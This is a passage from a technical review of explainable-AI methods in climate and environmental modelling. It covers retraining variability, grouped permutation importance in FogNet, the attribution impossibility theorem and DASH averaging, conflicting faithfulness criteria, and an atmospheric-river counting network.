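For each level, they generated datasets of 1,000, 10,000, 100,000 and a million maps, and invented a new additive formula for the networks to learn. They then trained ten networks on each dataset, 360 in all. The ten networks differed only in the random numbers that set their initial weights. The researchers used the gradient, input times gradient and SHAP to explain each network's predictions for 100 validation maps, and compared each attribution with the correct one and with those from the other nine networks. They included the gradient only as a check, since it measures sensitivity.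 They also tried LIME, but dropped it because its explanations had almost no correlation with the correct attributions.

Krell and colleagues expected the average match with the correct attribution to get worse as correlation increased, but it did not. With 1,000 maps, the average match even improved at first, probably because smoother maps made the task easier to learn. At the lower levels of correlation, most explanations were about equally close to the correct attribution. From the sixth level on, they varied much more, and more of them were badly wrong despite the better average. A modeller who trains only one network sees only one of these possible explanations, and it could be a badly wrong one.

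More data largely removed the effect. With a million maps, the networks learned the formula closely, and their attributions matched the correct ones well at every level of correlation. Few environmental records are that long, since a century of monthly observations contains only 1,200 maps.

### Which problem dominated

A wide spread could mean that the networks had learned different functions or that the explanation methods had become less faithful. Krell and colleagues used two masking tests to distinguish between these. One sets 50 random cells to zero, repeats this 30 times, and checks whether the prediction changes most when the masked cells have the largest total attribution. The other changes one cell at a time to each of five typical values and compares the size of the average effect on the prediction with the size of the cell's attribution. Neither score fell as correlation increased,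 and both rose slightly at first. The researchers concluded that the explanations still described the networks about as well as before, and that the networks had learned different functions.

They found further support by applying SHAP to square blocks of cells and, separately, adding up the SHAP scores of the individual cells in each block. The two results were almost identical. They argue that the sums should have differed from the block scores if correlation had corrupted the scores of individual cells.

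This second argument is weaker than it looks. When a model adds up separate effects, the SHAP score of a block must equal the sum of its cells' scores, however strongly the cells are correlated. The networks were learning an additive formula, so the block scores and summed cell scores were likely to match closely anyway. The masking tests also suit additive models, since hiding one cell has the same effect whatever the others contain. The benchmark therefore shows that retraining can change an explanation even when the method works well, but not that methods stay faithful for a model that depends on combinations of correlated inputs, such as the one in the two-gauge example. Krell and colleagues acknowledge that their results may depend on the additive formula and on their type of network.

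### Explaining blocks instead of cells

The block scores matched the correct attribution substantially better when the blocks grew from one cell to two by two, and further increases up to eight by eight helped less. The improvement tended to be larger in the more strongly correlated datasets. This suggests that the networks differed mostly in which cell they used within a small neighbourhood.

Suppose one cell in a block of four contributes 4 to the correct answer. One network might rely on that cell alone, giving scores of (4, 0, 0, 0), and another might use all four equally, giving (1, 1, 1, 1). The scores for individual cells are very different, but they add up to 4 in both networks.

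Grouping cells into blocks loses detail, since a two-by-two block on this coarse global grid spans about 20 degrees of latitude. Blocks also cannot reconcile explanations from networks that rely on regions far apart, for instance if one uses the tropical Pacific and another uses a part of the Indian Ocean that warms at the same time.

### Retrained networks as a warning sign

Researchers with real data can't compare an explanation with the correct attribution, but they can retrain the network and compare the explanations. In the benchmark, the more the ten networks' attributions agreed on a map, the closer they came to the correct attribution, and the relationship was roughly linear. Krell and colleagues therefore propose using variation between retrained networks as a warning. If the attributions differ a lot, the modeller should be cautious about using any one of them to draw conclusions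 about the climate. Prediction accuracy gives a separate check, because an inaccurate network may not have learned how the predictors relate to the outcome.

Low agreement between networks is more informative than high agreement. If each network's attribution had a correlation of c with the correct one and the rest were independent error, two networks' attributions would have a correlation of c² with each other, or only 0.36 when c is 0.6. But Krell and colleagues found that the correlations between networks were distributed similarly to the correlations with the correct attribution. This suggests that the networks shared some of their errors, which is plausible because they had learned from the same maps. A bias in the training data would affect every retrained network and could leave them in close agreement.

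Retraining can reveal differences between models that fit equally well, which comparing explanation methods on a single model cannot. In the landslide example, retraining might produce model A once and model B the next time, and a single explanation method would be enough to show the difference. The paper suggests repeating the experiment with other datasets and network types before relying on the relationship.

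### FogNet

Grouping inputs can also change the explanation of a single model. Krell, Kamangir and colleagues (2023), in *Aggregation strategies to improve XAI for geoscience models*, studied FogNet, a neural network that predicts fog at an airport on the Texas coast 24 hours ahead. Its input is a stack of 384 maps, called channels, each showing one variable at one height and time. The channels form five groups:

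- wind at different heights
- turbulence and specific humidity
- temperature and relative humidity at different heights
- surface moisture, visibility and vertical air motion
- sea-surface temperature and its difference from the air above

The groups are correlated with one another for physical reasons. For example, warm air above cooler air suppresses vertical mixing, which reduces turbulence and changes the surface wind.

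The researchers calculated permutation importance with three groupings of the same inputs. They shuffled small patches within a channel, then whole channels, then whole groups. To compare the results, they added up the patch and channel scores within each group.

| What they shuffled together | Temperature and humidity profile | Surface moisture, visibility and vertical motion |
|---|---|---|
| Patches | Almost no importance | Most important group |
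| Channels | Similar to wind and turbulence | Most important group |
| Whole groups | Substantial importance | Least important group |

A modeller might remove the temperature and humidity profile from FogNet based on the results for patches alone, but would keep it and might question the surface variables instead based on the results for whole groups.

Some of this follows from how permutation importance works. Suppose a model averages 100 cells that always share the same value, with a variance of 1. Shuffling one cell changes the prediction by a hundredth of the change in that cell, so the squared error grows by 2/10,000. The increases from shuffling each of the 100 cells separately add up to 0.02. Shuffling the cells together increases the squared error by 2, which is 100 times as much. Patch scores therefore understate the importance of any pattern that the model uses across a large area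 or many heights.

The result for the temperature profile also has a meteorological reason. An increase in temperature with height is critical to fog formation, while the temperature at one height is little help in predicting fog. Shuffling a patch at one height leaves most of the profile intact. Krell and colleagues conclude that FogNet learned large-scale patterns in the first three groups, whose importance shrank as the pieces became smaller, and more local patterns in the other two. They use each grouping to answer a separate question about the model. The patch scores show what matters in isolation, and comparing the groupings shows the scale of the patterns the model uses.

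Using three groupings made this reading more convincing than two would have. Importance fell steadily from groups to channels to patches, which would be less likely if the difference were only noise. However, the patch scores were noisy, and the maps from the three 80-hour runs had little in common, although the totals for each channel were fairly consistent. Nobody knows FogNet's correct attribution, so the researchers used meteorological knowledge to test whether the explanation was plausible.

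The researchers also removed each of FogNet's five input groups in turn and retrained the network. The groups then appeared more equal in importance than they did under permutation. The researchers suggest that a retrained network could find other ways to predict fog from the remaining inputs. Retraining therefore shows whether a group is replaceable, which is different from how much the original FogNet used it.

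### No ranking can satisfy every model

In May 2026, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, in *The Attribution Impossibility*, proved a limit on how far anyone can solve the problem of equally accurate models. Their theorem concerns global rankings of inputs and three properties that a modeller might want:

- **Faithful:** if a model's attribution for rain is larger than for elevation, the ranking puts rain first.
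- **Stable:** the ranking is the same for every model that the training procedure can produce.
- **Complete:** the ranking puts one input above the other in every pair, without ties. (This is unrelated to the completeness of integrated gradients.)

The theorem assumes that for any two inputs in a correlated group, training can produce one model that gives the first a larger attribution and another that gives the second a larger attribution. The proof is short. Models A and B from the landslide example rank rain and elevation in opposite orders. A complete ranking must put one of them first, say rain. A stable ranking must then also put rain first for model B. But B relies on elevation, so the ranking isn't faithful to B. Putting elevation first would make it unfaithful to A. The proof is also written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step.

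The result holds for any attribution method because it takes each model's scores as given, so using more methods cannot avoid it. However, it depends almost entirely on the assumption that training can produce some models that rank one predictor first and others that rank the other first. Caraker and colleagues show that this happens when the inputs are interchangeable, meaning that swapping them leaves the data statistically unchanged, and the training procedure has no built-in bias towards either. Two sensors measuring the same soil moisture might meet this condition. Rain and elevation usually do not, because each carries some information that the other lacks. If rain is clearly the better predictor, every accurate model may rank it first, and the theorem then does not apply to that pair.

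The stability requirement is also strict, since a single exception violates it. In practice, a modeller needs to know how often the order changes. For two interchangeable inputs, Caraker and colleagues calculate that two independently trained models will rank them in different orders half the time. Their survey of 77 public datasets found unstable rankings in 68%.

The size of the distortion depends on the type of model. Gradient boosting, a common choice for tables of environmental data, builds decision trees one after another, and each tree corrects the errors left by the earlier ones. If the first tree happens to use rain instead of elevation, the remaining errors slightly favour rain again. In a simplified theory, the favoured input's attribution is larger than that of its correlated partner by a factor of

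1 / (1 − ρ²)

where ρ is the correlation between them. At ρ = 0.9 this is 5.3. In the researchers' experiments, the models used the favoured input only 1.3 to 2.5 times as often, depending on the depth of the trees, so the formula is a rough guide at best. A random forest trains its trees independently, so the imbalance shrinks as the number of trees grows.

### Averaging over models with DASH

The proposed remedy is DASH, which averages attributions from many independently trained models. Unlike merging across methods, this combines results from one method applied in the same way each time, so the scores all measure the same kind of quantity. *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations*, a companion paper by Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), describes the full procedure:

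1. Train 200 gradient-boosting models with random settings, letting each tree see only 10% to 50% of the inputs.
2. Keep the models that predict almost as well as the best one.
3. From these, choose up to 30 that use the inputs in different ways.
4. Calculate SHAP values for each model and average them.
5. Measure how much each input's scores vary between models.

The researchers repeated the whole procedure 50 times and measured stability as the average rank correlation between the resulting rankings. They compared DASH with the usual practice of explaining the best single model, and with a simpler average over models that differ only in their random seeds:

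| Data | Best single model | Average over seeds | DASH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial, linear, ρ = 0.9 | 0.958 | 0.978 | 0.977 |
| Artificial, nonlinear, ρ = 0.9 | 0.811 | 0.857 | 0.887 |
| Breast tumours | 0.376 | 0.862 | 0.925 |
| Superconducting materials | 0.840 | 0.924 | 0.964 |
| California house prices | 0.969 | 0.977 | 0.978 |

Most of the gain comes from averaging over independent models, and the simpler average is often nearly as good. Training a single larger model, with about as many trees as the whole DASH collection, did not help. It scored 0.938 on the linear data, worse than the usual practice. The problem is severe in the tumour data because many inputs, such as radius, perimeter and area, measure almost the same thing.

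These scores measure only repeatability, so a procedure that always returned the same arbitrary ranking would score 1. The researchers also compared the rankings with "true" importances on the artificial data, but they defined these by giving every input in a correlated group equal credit, which is what DASH aims to do. They acknowledge that this definition partly determines the result. None of the datasets comes from flood, landslide or climate modelling.

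How many models a modeller needs depends on how close two inputs are. If Δ is the difference between their average attributions and σ is how much that difference varies from model to model, keeping the risk of a reversed order to 5% takes about

M = 2.71 × σ² / Δ²

models. When Δ is 0.35 of σ, 23 models are enough. When it is 0.15 of σ, the number is about 120. For interchangeable inputs Δ is zero, and no number of models will separate them. DASH then gives up completeness and reports a tie. With a finite number of models the two averages will rarely be exactly equal, so the researchers use a statistical test to decide which inputs to treat as tied.

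### What the average describes

Averaging the attributions of landslide models A, B and C gives rain and elevation a value of 3 each. This matches model C but is wrong about A, which ignores elevation, and B, which ignores rain. Caraker and colleagues describe the average as an explanation of the population of models that the training procedure produces. The average correctly shows that the data do not support one input over the other.

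Averaging signed SHAP values also gives the exact SHAP explanation of a model that averages the individual predictions, because SHAP is linear, provided the baseline data are the same throughout. A hydrologist who issues the average of 30 flood models can therefore use DASH to explain that forecast. This does not hold if the hydrologist averages the sizes of the scores and ignores their signs. If snow cover contributes +2 in one model and −2 in another, its contributions cancel in the averaged forecast, but their average size is still 2.

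If the hydrologist issues forecasts from only one of the models, the average may be a poor description of that model. For uses such as finding faults in a deployed model, Caraker and colleagues recommend reporting the model's own SHAP values alongside the average, with a warning that the ranking of correlated inputs is unstable.

Averaging also works less well when the models have learned different relationships. One flood model might predict flooding from rain alone, while another predicts it only when rain falls on wet soil. On the nonlinear data, DASH was more stable than a single model when the inputs were strongly correlated, but had little advantage otherwise. Caraker and colleagues suggest that averaging over different interactions adds noise instead of cancelling out arbitrary choices.

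A tie also does not mean that both inputs affect the outcome. If rain triggers the landslides and elevation is merely correlated with rain, DASH can still divide the credit equally, because the models can use either input to predict landslides. To separate their effects, the researcher would need records from places where rain does not rise with elevation, such as dry plateaus and wet lowlands, rather than more models trained on the same records.

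## Is it better to test the methods and keep the best one?

An average over methods or models includes poor explanations along with good ones. The main alternative is to score each explanation method on the task and keep the one that scores best. Bommer, Kretschmer and colleagues (2024), in *Finding the right XAI method*, developed a procedure for this in climate science. Unlike the synthetic benchmarks, it doesn't require a known correct attribution, so a modeller can use it on a real network.

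### Predicting the decade from a temperature map

The researchers used 40 simulations of the years 1920 to 2080 from one climate model. The simulations differ only in their starting weather. Each simulated year gives a global map of average temperature with 13,680 cells, scaled so that zero is that cell's average. A network receives one map and assigns a probability to each of 20 decades.

Two networks were trained to identify the decade a map came from. The fully connected network treats the map as a long list of numbers, while the convolutional network keeps the grid and looks for local patterns. The fully connected network put 67% of the test maps in the right decade and the convolutional network 71%, so the difference in accuracy is unlikely to account for differences between their explanations.

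The team then applied nine explanation methods to the fully connected network. Five are attribution methods: input times gradient, integrated gradients, Deep SHAP, and the z-rule and α1β0 rule of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). The other four measure sensitivity: the gradient, SmoothGrad, NoiseGrad and FusionGrad. NoiseGrad averages gradients over noisy copies of the network's weights, and FusionGrad adds noise to both the weights and the input map. For the convolutional network, the team added the composite LRP rule.

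For a simulated map of the year 2068, Deep SHAP and the z-rule gave some areas opposite signs. They also differed over the North Atlantic, where a patch of ocean cools while most of the world warms. An earlier study by Labe and Barnes found that this patch contributed to the network's predictions in every decade. Both methods measured attribution against average temperatures, so a difference in baselines can't explain the conflict.

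### Five properties

Bommer and colleagues scored the methods on five properties, with two measures for each:

| Property | What the researchers did | What a good explanation does |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness | Added slight random noise to the map | Changes little |
| Faithfulness | Masked cells and ran the network again | Gives high scores to cells whose masking changes the prediction |
| Randomization | Altered the network's weights, or explained a decade it had not predicted | Changes a lot |
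| Complexity | Measured how concentrated the scores are | Gives most of the weight to a few cells |
| Localization | Counted how many top-ranked cells lie in the North Atlantic | Ranks that region highly |

The measures have different scales, so the researchers converted each into a skill score, as weather forecasters do. If q is a method's result and q₀ is the result for an explanation made of random numbers, then

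skill = 1 − q/q₀ when a perfect result is 0

skill = (q − q₀)/(1 − q₀) when a perfect result is 1

A perfect method has a skill of 1, and a method no better than random numbers has a skill of 0.

### A masking test

Suppose a flood model adds up a rain index r, soil wetness w and snowmelt m, and issues a warning when the total exceeds 5:

f = 4r + 2w + m

On a day when all three inputs equal 1, the total is 7 and the model issues a warning. Explanation A gives the inputs scores of 4, 2 and 1, and explanation B gives them 1, 2 and 4. Setting A's top input, rain, to zero reduces the total to 3 and cancels the warning, so A passes this test. B fails because setting its top input, snowmelt, to zero reduces the total only to 6 and the warning stays.

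ROAD, one of the two faithfulness measures, applies this idea to whole maps. Bommer and colleagues masked the top 1% of cells, then the top 2%, and so on up to 50%, and recorded how often the network still predicted the same decade. An explanation counted as more faithful if masking its top cells changed the predictions faster.

The other measure, faithfulness correlation, masks random groups of 40 cells. It then correlates each group's total score with the resulting change in the prediction. In the flood example, masking rain and wetness lowers the prediction by 6, rain and snowmelt by 5, and wetness and snowmelt by 3. A's scores for these pairs also add up to 6, 5 and 3, so the correlation is 1. B's add up to 3, 5 and 6, so the correlation is −0.93.

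### A randomization test

A randomization test alters the trained weights and checks whether the explanation changes too. For a smaller flood model, f = 3r + w, on a day when r = 10 and w = 1, the test might replace the weights 3 and 1 with 1 and 4. The gradient changes from (3, 1) to (1, 4), so the ranking reverses and the gradient passes. Input times gradient changes from (30, 1) to (10, 4) but still ranks rain first, so it fails.

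But input times gradient is correct for both the original model and the altered one. Rain contributes more than wetness in each because there is so much rain that day. The test can identify methods whose explanations barely depend on the network's weights, such as guided backpropagation, but a moderate score may mean only that the explanation depends partly on the size of the inputs.

### Which methods did well

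The scores for the fully connected network, averaged over 50 explanations, were:

| Property | Skill | Did best | Did worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness | 0.85 to 0.93 | Little difference between methods | – |
| Faithfulness | Up to 0.6 | Input times gradient, integrated gradients, LRP z-rule | Sensitivity methods |
| Randomization (altered weights) | 0.58 to 0.99 | Sensitivity methods | LRP α1β0 |
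| Complexity (sparseness) | Up to 0.47 | Attribution methods | Sensitivity methods |
| Localization | Up to 0.33 | LRP α1β0 | Most sensitivity methods |

No method was best on every property. The α1β0 rule was best at highlighting the North Atlantic (localization), but it scored at most 0.42 for faithfulness and was worst on the randomization test. A modeller who compared methods by localization alone would have chosen the rule that produced a convincing but wrong map of the circles and squares. Localization is closer to a test of plausibility, because a faithful explanation of a network that had learned to ignore the North Atlantic would score low. Bommer and colleagues also suspect that they chose the region's size or location poorly.

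Randomization scores were lower, between 0.1 and 0.58, when the researchers explained a decade that the network had not predicted. They attribute this to the task, because neighbouring decades have similar temperatures and similar explanations may be appropriate for them.

Some results changed with the network. On the convolutional network, the α1β0 rule fell from first to second-last for localization, and Deep SHAP became less faithful. The composite LRP rule was the most robust method on this network but less faithful than the other leading attribution methods, although Mamalakis and colleagues had found it the most faithful on their benchmark of circles and squares. A ranking from one published benchmark is therefore a weak reason to choose a method for another task, which supports the case for testing methods on the task itself.

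In the proposed procedure, the modeller decides which properties matter, scores every method on them, and uses the scores or ranks to pick one. For the fully connected network, Bommer and colleagues chose the z-rule and concluded from its map that the network relied heavily on the cooling patch in the North Atlantic. Although the procedure is meant to choose one method, they also advised running SmoothGrad, because it does well on the randomization test and the z-rule does not.

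The scores also did not resolve the original conflict. Deep SHAP was among the more faithful methods on this network, but it disagreed with the z-rule about the North Atlantic. A method that scores well on average over 50 maps can still be wrong about one region in one year.

### Faithfulness criteria that contradict each other

Of the two faithfulness measures, ROAD gave all the sensitivity methods positive skill, but faithfulness correlation gave some of them negative skill. A model with one input, f = 2x, shows how a sensitivity method can score negatively. Masking x with zero lowers the output by 6 if x is 3, but raises it by 6 if x is −3. An attribution changes sign accordingly, while the gradient is 2 in both cases. Bommer and colleagues acknowledge that sensitivity methods inherently score lower because faithfulness tests assess contributions. The low scores confirm that a gradient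 is not an attribution, but they don't show that it measures sensitivity incorrectly.

Criteria can also conflict when every explanation is an attribution. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, proved this for three common criteria with one small model. Its four inputs, here A to D, are each either present or absent. The output is 20 when all are present, and removing A, B, C or D alone lowers it by 12, 3, 2 or 1. The criteria are:

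- **Infidelity:** the average squared gap between each input's score and the effect of removing that input. Lower is better.
- **Sufficiency:** how far the output falls when only the two top-ranked inputs remain. Lower is better.
- **Comprehensiveness:** how far the output falls when the two top-ranked inputs are removed. Higher is better.

| Scores for A, B, C, D | Top two | Infidelity | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness |
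|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | A, B | **0** | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | B, C | 25.5 | **13** | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | C, D | 28 | 14 | **19** |

Each explanation does better on one criterion. The scores 12, 3, 2 and 1 are the exact effects of removing each input, but A and B alone give an output of only 1. Because the calculations are exact, more samples would not help us choose between the explanations.

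Shanklin and colleagues argue that a list of scores can be interpreted as different claims about the model. It could mean that the prediction depends on the top inputs, that those inputs are enough to produce it, or that each score predicts the effect of a change. They rewrote eight published criteria in a common form to show where these choices of interpretation enter, and concluded that the choices have to be justified by how the explanation will be used. Their example is the reasons that American lenders must give for refusing credit, where the law settles some of the choices and leaves others open.

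A hydrologist can often say which criterion matters. Comprehensiveness is relevant when the aim is to find which river gauges would ruin the forecast if they failed together, and sufficiency when it is to find which gauges are enough to keep the forecast running after a budget cut. The answers can differ for the same model, so the method that scores best on one criterion may not be the right choice for the other.

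The proof shows that such reversals can happen, not how often they do. But a modeller has many criteria to choose from. In *Unifying VXAI*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025) reviewed 362 publications on evaluating explanations, sorted the measures in them into 41 groups, and found no consensus on which to use.

### Weather that cannot occur

Masking creates a further problem in environmental data because, as Higgs and colleagues point out, physical balances and correlations in space and time usually prevent one input from changing alone. Masking a single cell in the middle of a heatwave by setting it to its average temperature produces a map that could not occur in the atmosphere. The network was not trained on such maps, so its response may have little relation to how it handles real ones.

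Suppose two neighbouring cells, a and b, never differ by more than 1 °C in real data. A network has learned to average them, but it behaves erratically when they differ by more:

f = (a + b)/2 + 5 × max(0, |a − b| − 1)

The last term is zero on every real map. On a day when both cells are 6 °C above average, the output is 6, and a sensible attribution gives each cell 3. Masking a with zero should then lower the output by 3, but it raises the output to 28 because the last term is not zero on the masked map. The attribution would fail the test even though it describes the network correctly on every real map. If the modeller masks both cells together, the output falls by 6, which is the sum of the two scores.

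For this reason, Higgs and colleagues suggest changing coherent groups of variables, such as a whole weather system or several fields that vary together. The modeller then has to decide what belongs in a group, and the test can no longer be used to check how a method divides credit among the variables in that group.

Bommer and colleagues warn that faithfulness scores also depend strongly on the value used to replace masked cells. For standardised weather data, they recommend uniform random values, because these most resemble noise. Random values remove the information in the masked cells, but a patch of them is not realistic weather.

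### When a sharp change is correct

Robustness tests are based on the assumption that nearly identical inputs should have nearly identical explanations. This assumption can fail wherever a system has a threshold. Suppose a model predicts no flood damage while a river is below 5 metres, and 4 units of damage for each metre above that. The gradient is 0 at 4.9 metres and 4 at 5.1 metres, and both values are correct.

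One of the robustness measures that Bommer and colleagues used is the largest ratio of the change in an explanation to the change in the input. Between water levels of 4.9 and 5.1 metres, the gradient changes by 4, so its ratio is 4/0.2 = 20. Integrated gradients with a baseline of zero rises from 0 to 0.4, a ratio of 2. A useless method that gave 2 at every water level would have a ratio of 0, the best possible score.

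Higgs and colleagues make the same objection about tipping points and other regimes where small disturbances have large effects. They argue that in such cases an explanation may lack robustness because it is physically realistic. In the Lorenz-63 system, for example, a correct explanation has to change quickly near the centre, where a slight shift can send the state into the other lobe. A modeller who chose a method for its robustness could lose this information in the situations that are hardest to forecast.

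Robustness scores also depend on the kind of noise used. *Explanation of Dynamic Physical Field Predictions using WassersteinGrad* (2026) examined neural networks for weather forecasting and found that noisy inputs systematically move the highlighted areas of an attribution map to physically wrong places, as well as adding speckle. SmoothGrad relies on the usual random noise, which the paper describes as physically uninformed, so a researcher who adds SmoothGrad as a second opinion should check whether its highlighted areas have moved.

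Some robustness is still desirable. If an explanation changes greatly when the model's output and gradient barely change, the cause is more likely to be sampling error or a fault in the method. Comparing the change in the explanation with the changes in the output and gradient is more informative than the robustness score alone.

### Tests in which removing an input is normal

One way to avoid unrealistic masked inputs is to train the network on them. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti, 2026) starts from an existing set of artificial birds built from parts such as beaks, wings and tails. The training images include birds with parts missing, so an image without wings is not unusual for the network. The true importance of the wings is then the difference between the network's output with and without them.

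Here the correct attribution comes from the network itself, so it remains valid even when the network has learned the task badly. This is an advantage over the sea-surface temperature benchmark, where the correct attribution comes from the formula that generated the data.

The researchers turned the birds into black-and-white silhouettes, then into time series by recording the distance from the centre to each point on the outline. They also built a table with three inputs, each with 101 possible values between 0 and 1. For the table, they defined an input's true importance as the change in output when that input drops by one step.

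They compared the explanations with the truth using three measures. Overlap measures how closely the two distributions of importance match, with 1 as a perfect score. Separation measures how well an explanation distinguishes important points from randomly chosen ones, and 0.5 is chance. Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how much information about the true distribution an explanation loses. The table gives overlap and separation for five of the nine methods, including RISE, which hides many random parts of the input and averages the effects:

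| Method | Silhouettes: overlap | Silhouettes: separation | Time series: overlap | Table: overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.38 | 0.50 | – | 0.98 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.38 | 0.51 | – | 0.64 |
| LIME | 0.29 | 0.93 | 0.44 | 0.56 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.34 | 0.85 | 0.01 | 0.60 |
| RISE | 0.34 | 0.57 | 0.52 | – |

Even when the correct answer was known, the best method depended on how the researchers measured the match. On the silhouettes, LIME ranked last by overlap but first by separation. It assigned importance to whole regions of the image, which kept importance away from the background, but it divided that importance poorly among the parts of the bird.

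The gradient's near-perfect score on the table follows largely from the definition of truth. One step is a hundredth of an input's range, and for such a small change

f(x) − f(x with xᵢ one step lower) ≈ 0.01 × ∂f/∂xᵢ

The right-hand side is the gradient multiplied by a constant, so this test favours methods that measure sensitivity, whereas the faithfulness tests on the temperature maps favour methods that measure attribution. The gradient does well on this test and badly on the faithfulness tests, and a modeller who saw only one of the two studies could draw the wrong conclusion about it.

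Removing one part at a time also misses parts that can substitute for each other, as occlusion did with the two neighbouring river gauges. If either the beak or the tail is enough to identify a bird, removing only one of them doesn't change the identification, so both get a "true" importance of zero.

Miró-Nicolau and colleagues conclude that no single explanation method can be expected to do best on every task. A flood modeller could borrow their idea of leaving out random inputs during training, so that the model is trained on cases with missing gauge readings. That model might use its inputs differently from one trained on complete records, so the modeller would have to issue forecasts from the same model used in the tests.

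### Choosing, merging or filtering

A modeller who has test scores can keep the best method, ignore the scores and merge everything, or drop the worst methods and merge the rest. The earlier averaging example, in which three methods had squared errors of 0, 6 and 18, shows what depends on the quality of the test:

| Strategy | What the modeller needs to know | Error if the test ranks the methods correctly | Error if it ranks them in reverse |
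|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the best | Which method is best | 0 | 18 |
| Average all three | Nothing about their quality | 2.67 | 2.67 |
| Drop the worst, average the other two | Which method is worst | 1.5 | 6 |

If the test is either completely right or completely reversed, choosing one method has the lowest expected error when the test is right more than 89% of the time. Filtering is best between 74% and 89%, and plain averaging is best below 74%. Choosing needs the most reliable test because it gains the most when the test is right and loses the most when it is wrong. These percentages are specific to this invented example, but the order is likely to be similar whenever one method is much worse than the others.

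Random error in the scores is a smaller problem than bias in the test. If two methods are nearly equally faithful, 50 maps may not be enough to rank them correctly, but picking the slightly worse one does little harm. A biased test, such as a robustness test near a threshold, can consistently score the less faithful method higher, and using more maps won't correct that.

Merging fails when the methods share an error or measure different things, and filtering, including the kind Xu and colleagues used before voting, can fail in the same ways. Decker and colleagues use a weighted average, and by default they choose the weights to improve both robustness and faithfulness. This avoids having to either keep or discard each method entirely, but the weights will still favour the wrong methods if the robustness or masking test does.

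The tests are more reliable for ruling out methods than for ranking them. If an explanation stays the same after the network's weights have changed enough to alter the correct explanation, it can't be describing that network, whatever the modeller wants to know. Ranking the remaining methods makes sense only within one method family, with a criterion that matches the modeller's question. On the temperature maps, such a ranking would put input times gradient, integrated gradients and the z-rule close together at the top. The z-rule is equivalent to input times gradient in many networks, so the choice between those two hardly matters.

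When methods disagree about particular inputs, the modeller can test those inputs directly. In the 2068 map, for example, the modeller could replace the whole North Atlantic patch with the same region from an earlier decade, blend the edges, and see whether the probability the network assigns to the 2060s falls. Repeating this with patches from several simulations would show whether the cooling patch supported the prediction, without relying on Deep SHAP or the z-rule.

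## What has comparing methods shown in climate and weather prediction?

Replacing the North Atlantic patch would test one disputed region directly, but few climate studies run this kind of test. More often, researchers apply several explanation methods to one model, look for features that the maps share, and compare these with what meteorologists expect. Some studies use two methods without comparing them. In one reviewed by Higgs and colleagues, Abdullah and colleagues predicted dew point at 35 weather stations in Bangladesh. They used SHAP to rank the inputs over the whole record and LIME to explain single predictions, so the two results could not be checked against each other.

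### Counting atmospheric rivers

An atmospheric river is a long, narrow band of air that carries a lot of water vapour. Mamalakis and colleagues, who built the benchmark of circles and squares, also trained a convolutional network to count atmospheric rivers in maps from a climate simulation. Experts had marked the rivers on 456 simulated days. Because this is very little data for a deep network, the researchers cut each day's world map into six images, which gave them 2,370 for training and 366 for testing. Each image has three channels: the east–west wind, the north–south wind and the total water vapour overhead. The network classified each image as containing no rivers, one, or at least two, and was right for 62% of the test images.

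The researchers then explained one image in which the experts had marked two rivers and the network had correctly answered "two or more". The methods gave very different maps for the east–west wind:

| Method | What the map showed |
|---|---|
| Gradient, SmoothGrad, input times gradient, integrated gradients, LRP z-rule | Noise, with no readable pattern |
| PatternNet | Every area where the wind blew from the west |
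| PatternAttribution | Mainly one of the two rivers |
| Deep Taylor, LRP α1β0 | Both rivers most strongly, with positive scores only |
| Composite LRP, Deep SHAP | Both rivers, more clearly |
| Composite LRP, flat variant (all channels together) | Two broad patterns close to the marked rivers |

PatternNet, the only new method here, estimates which parts of an input carry information relevant to the task. This is different from attribution.

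Mamalakis and colleagues traced most of the differences to flaws in the methods that they had found using the circles and squares. The five noisy maps all came from methods that depend on the gradient, and Deep Taylor and α1β0 cannot show evidence against an answer. The researchers gave more weight to composite LRP and Deep SHAP, and concluded that the network had based its answer on the winds associated with the rivers. They recommend using many methods together and taking their known weaknesses into account.

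The known weaknesses did not predict every result, though. Deep SHAP was about as noisy as integrated gradients on the benchmark, but it gave one of the clearest maps for the atmospheric rivers. An analyst who used the benchmark to choose methods might well have dropped Deep SHAP.

The agreement is also narrower than it appears in the table. Six methods picked out at least one river, but four of them (α1β0, Deep Taylor and the two composite rules) rely on the α1β0 rule. Counting those four as one leaves three separate approaches, one of which found mainly one river.

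The researchers also explained why the network gave "no rivers" a low probability. The readable maps showed roughly the same patterns with the opposite sign, and the researchers took this as confirmation that the network had used the rivers. The α1β0 rule produces this reversal automatically, as it did with the circles and squares. Deep SHAP can give positive and negative scores in the same map, so its reversal is better evidence.

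*Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Bayesian Neural Networks* (2022) applied LRP and SHAP to a network that predicts ocean dynamics, and also argues that using both gives a fuller view of the network's skill. The network's parameters are probability distributions instead of single numbers, so a researcher can sample many versions of the network and explain each one. If LRP and SHAP differ no more than LRP's explanations differ between versions, the choice of method is not the main source of uncertainty.

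### What is an explanation of a weak model worth?

The atmospheric-river network was right on about 227 of its 366 test images, or 62%. Random guessing among the three answers would be right a third of the time, so the network had probably learned something, but how much depends on how common each answer is. If 55% of the images contained no river, a program that always answered "no rivers" would be right 55% of the time.

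An explanation can be faithful to a weak model, and finding out why a model fails is one of the best reasons to explain it. Explaining a single correct prediction does not show the cause of failure. If the maps for misclassified images also highlight the rivers, the network can detect rivers but may miscount them. If those maps highlight other weather systems, the network is misidentifying them as rivers. Comparing explanations of correct and incorrect predictions would help distinguish these two causes, even with only one reliable method.

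A weak model is a poor basis for conclusions about the atmosphere. The atmospheric network was right 62% of the time and was trained on 2,370 images, while the circles-and-squares network was trained on about 190 times as many. Krell and colleagues found that networks trained on small samples can rely on different inputs each time they are trained. Training again on the same 2,370 images might produce a network that is equally accurate but uses water vapour more than wind. All twelve methods could describe the first network correctly without revealing this possibility.

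The match with the experts' markings is evidence of plausibility. Mamalakis and colleagues say that the markings cannot serve as the correct attribution, because the network may use information from outside the rivers. A masking test would be more direct, and this task is unusually well suited to one because the correct answer after masking is known. If the researchers replaced one of the two rivers with ordinary background weather, a network that counts rivers should change its prediction from "two or more" to "one".

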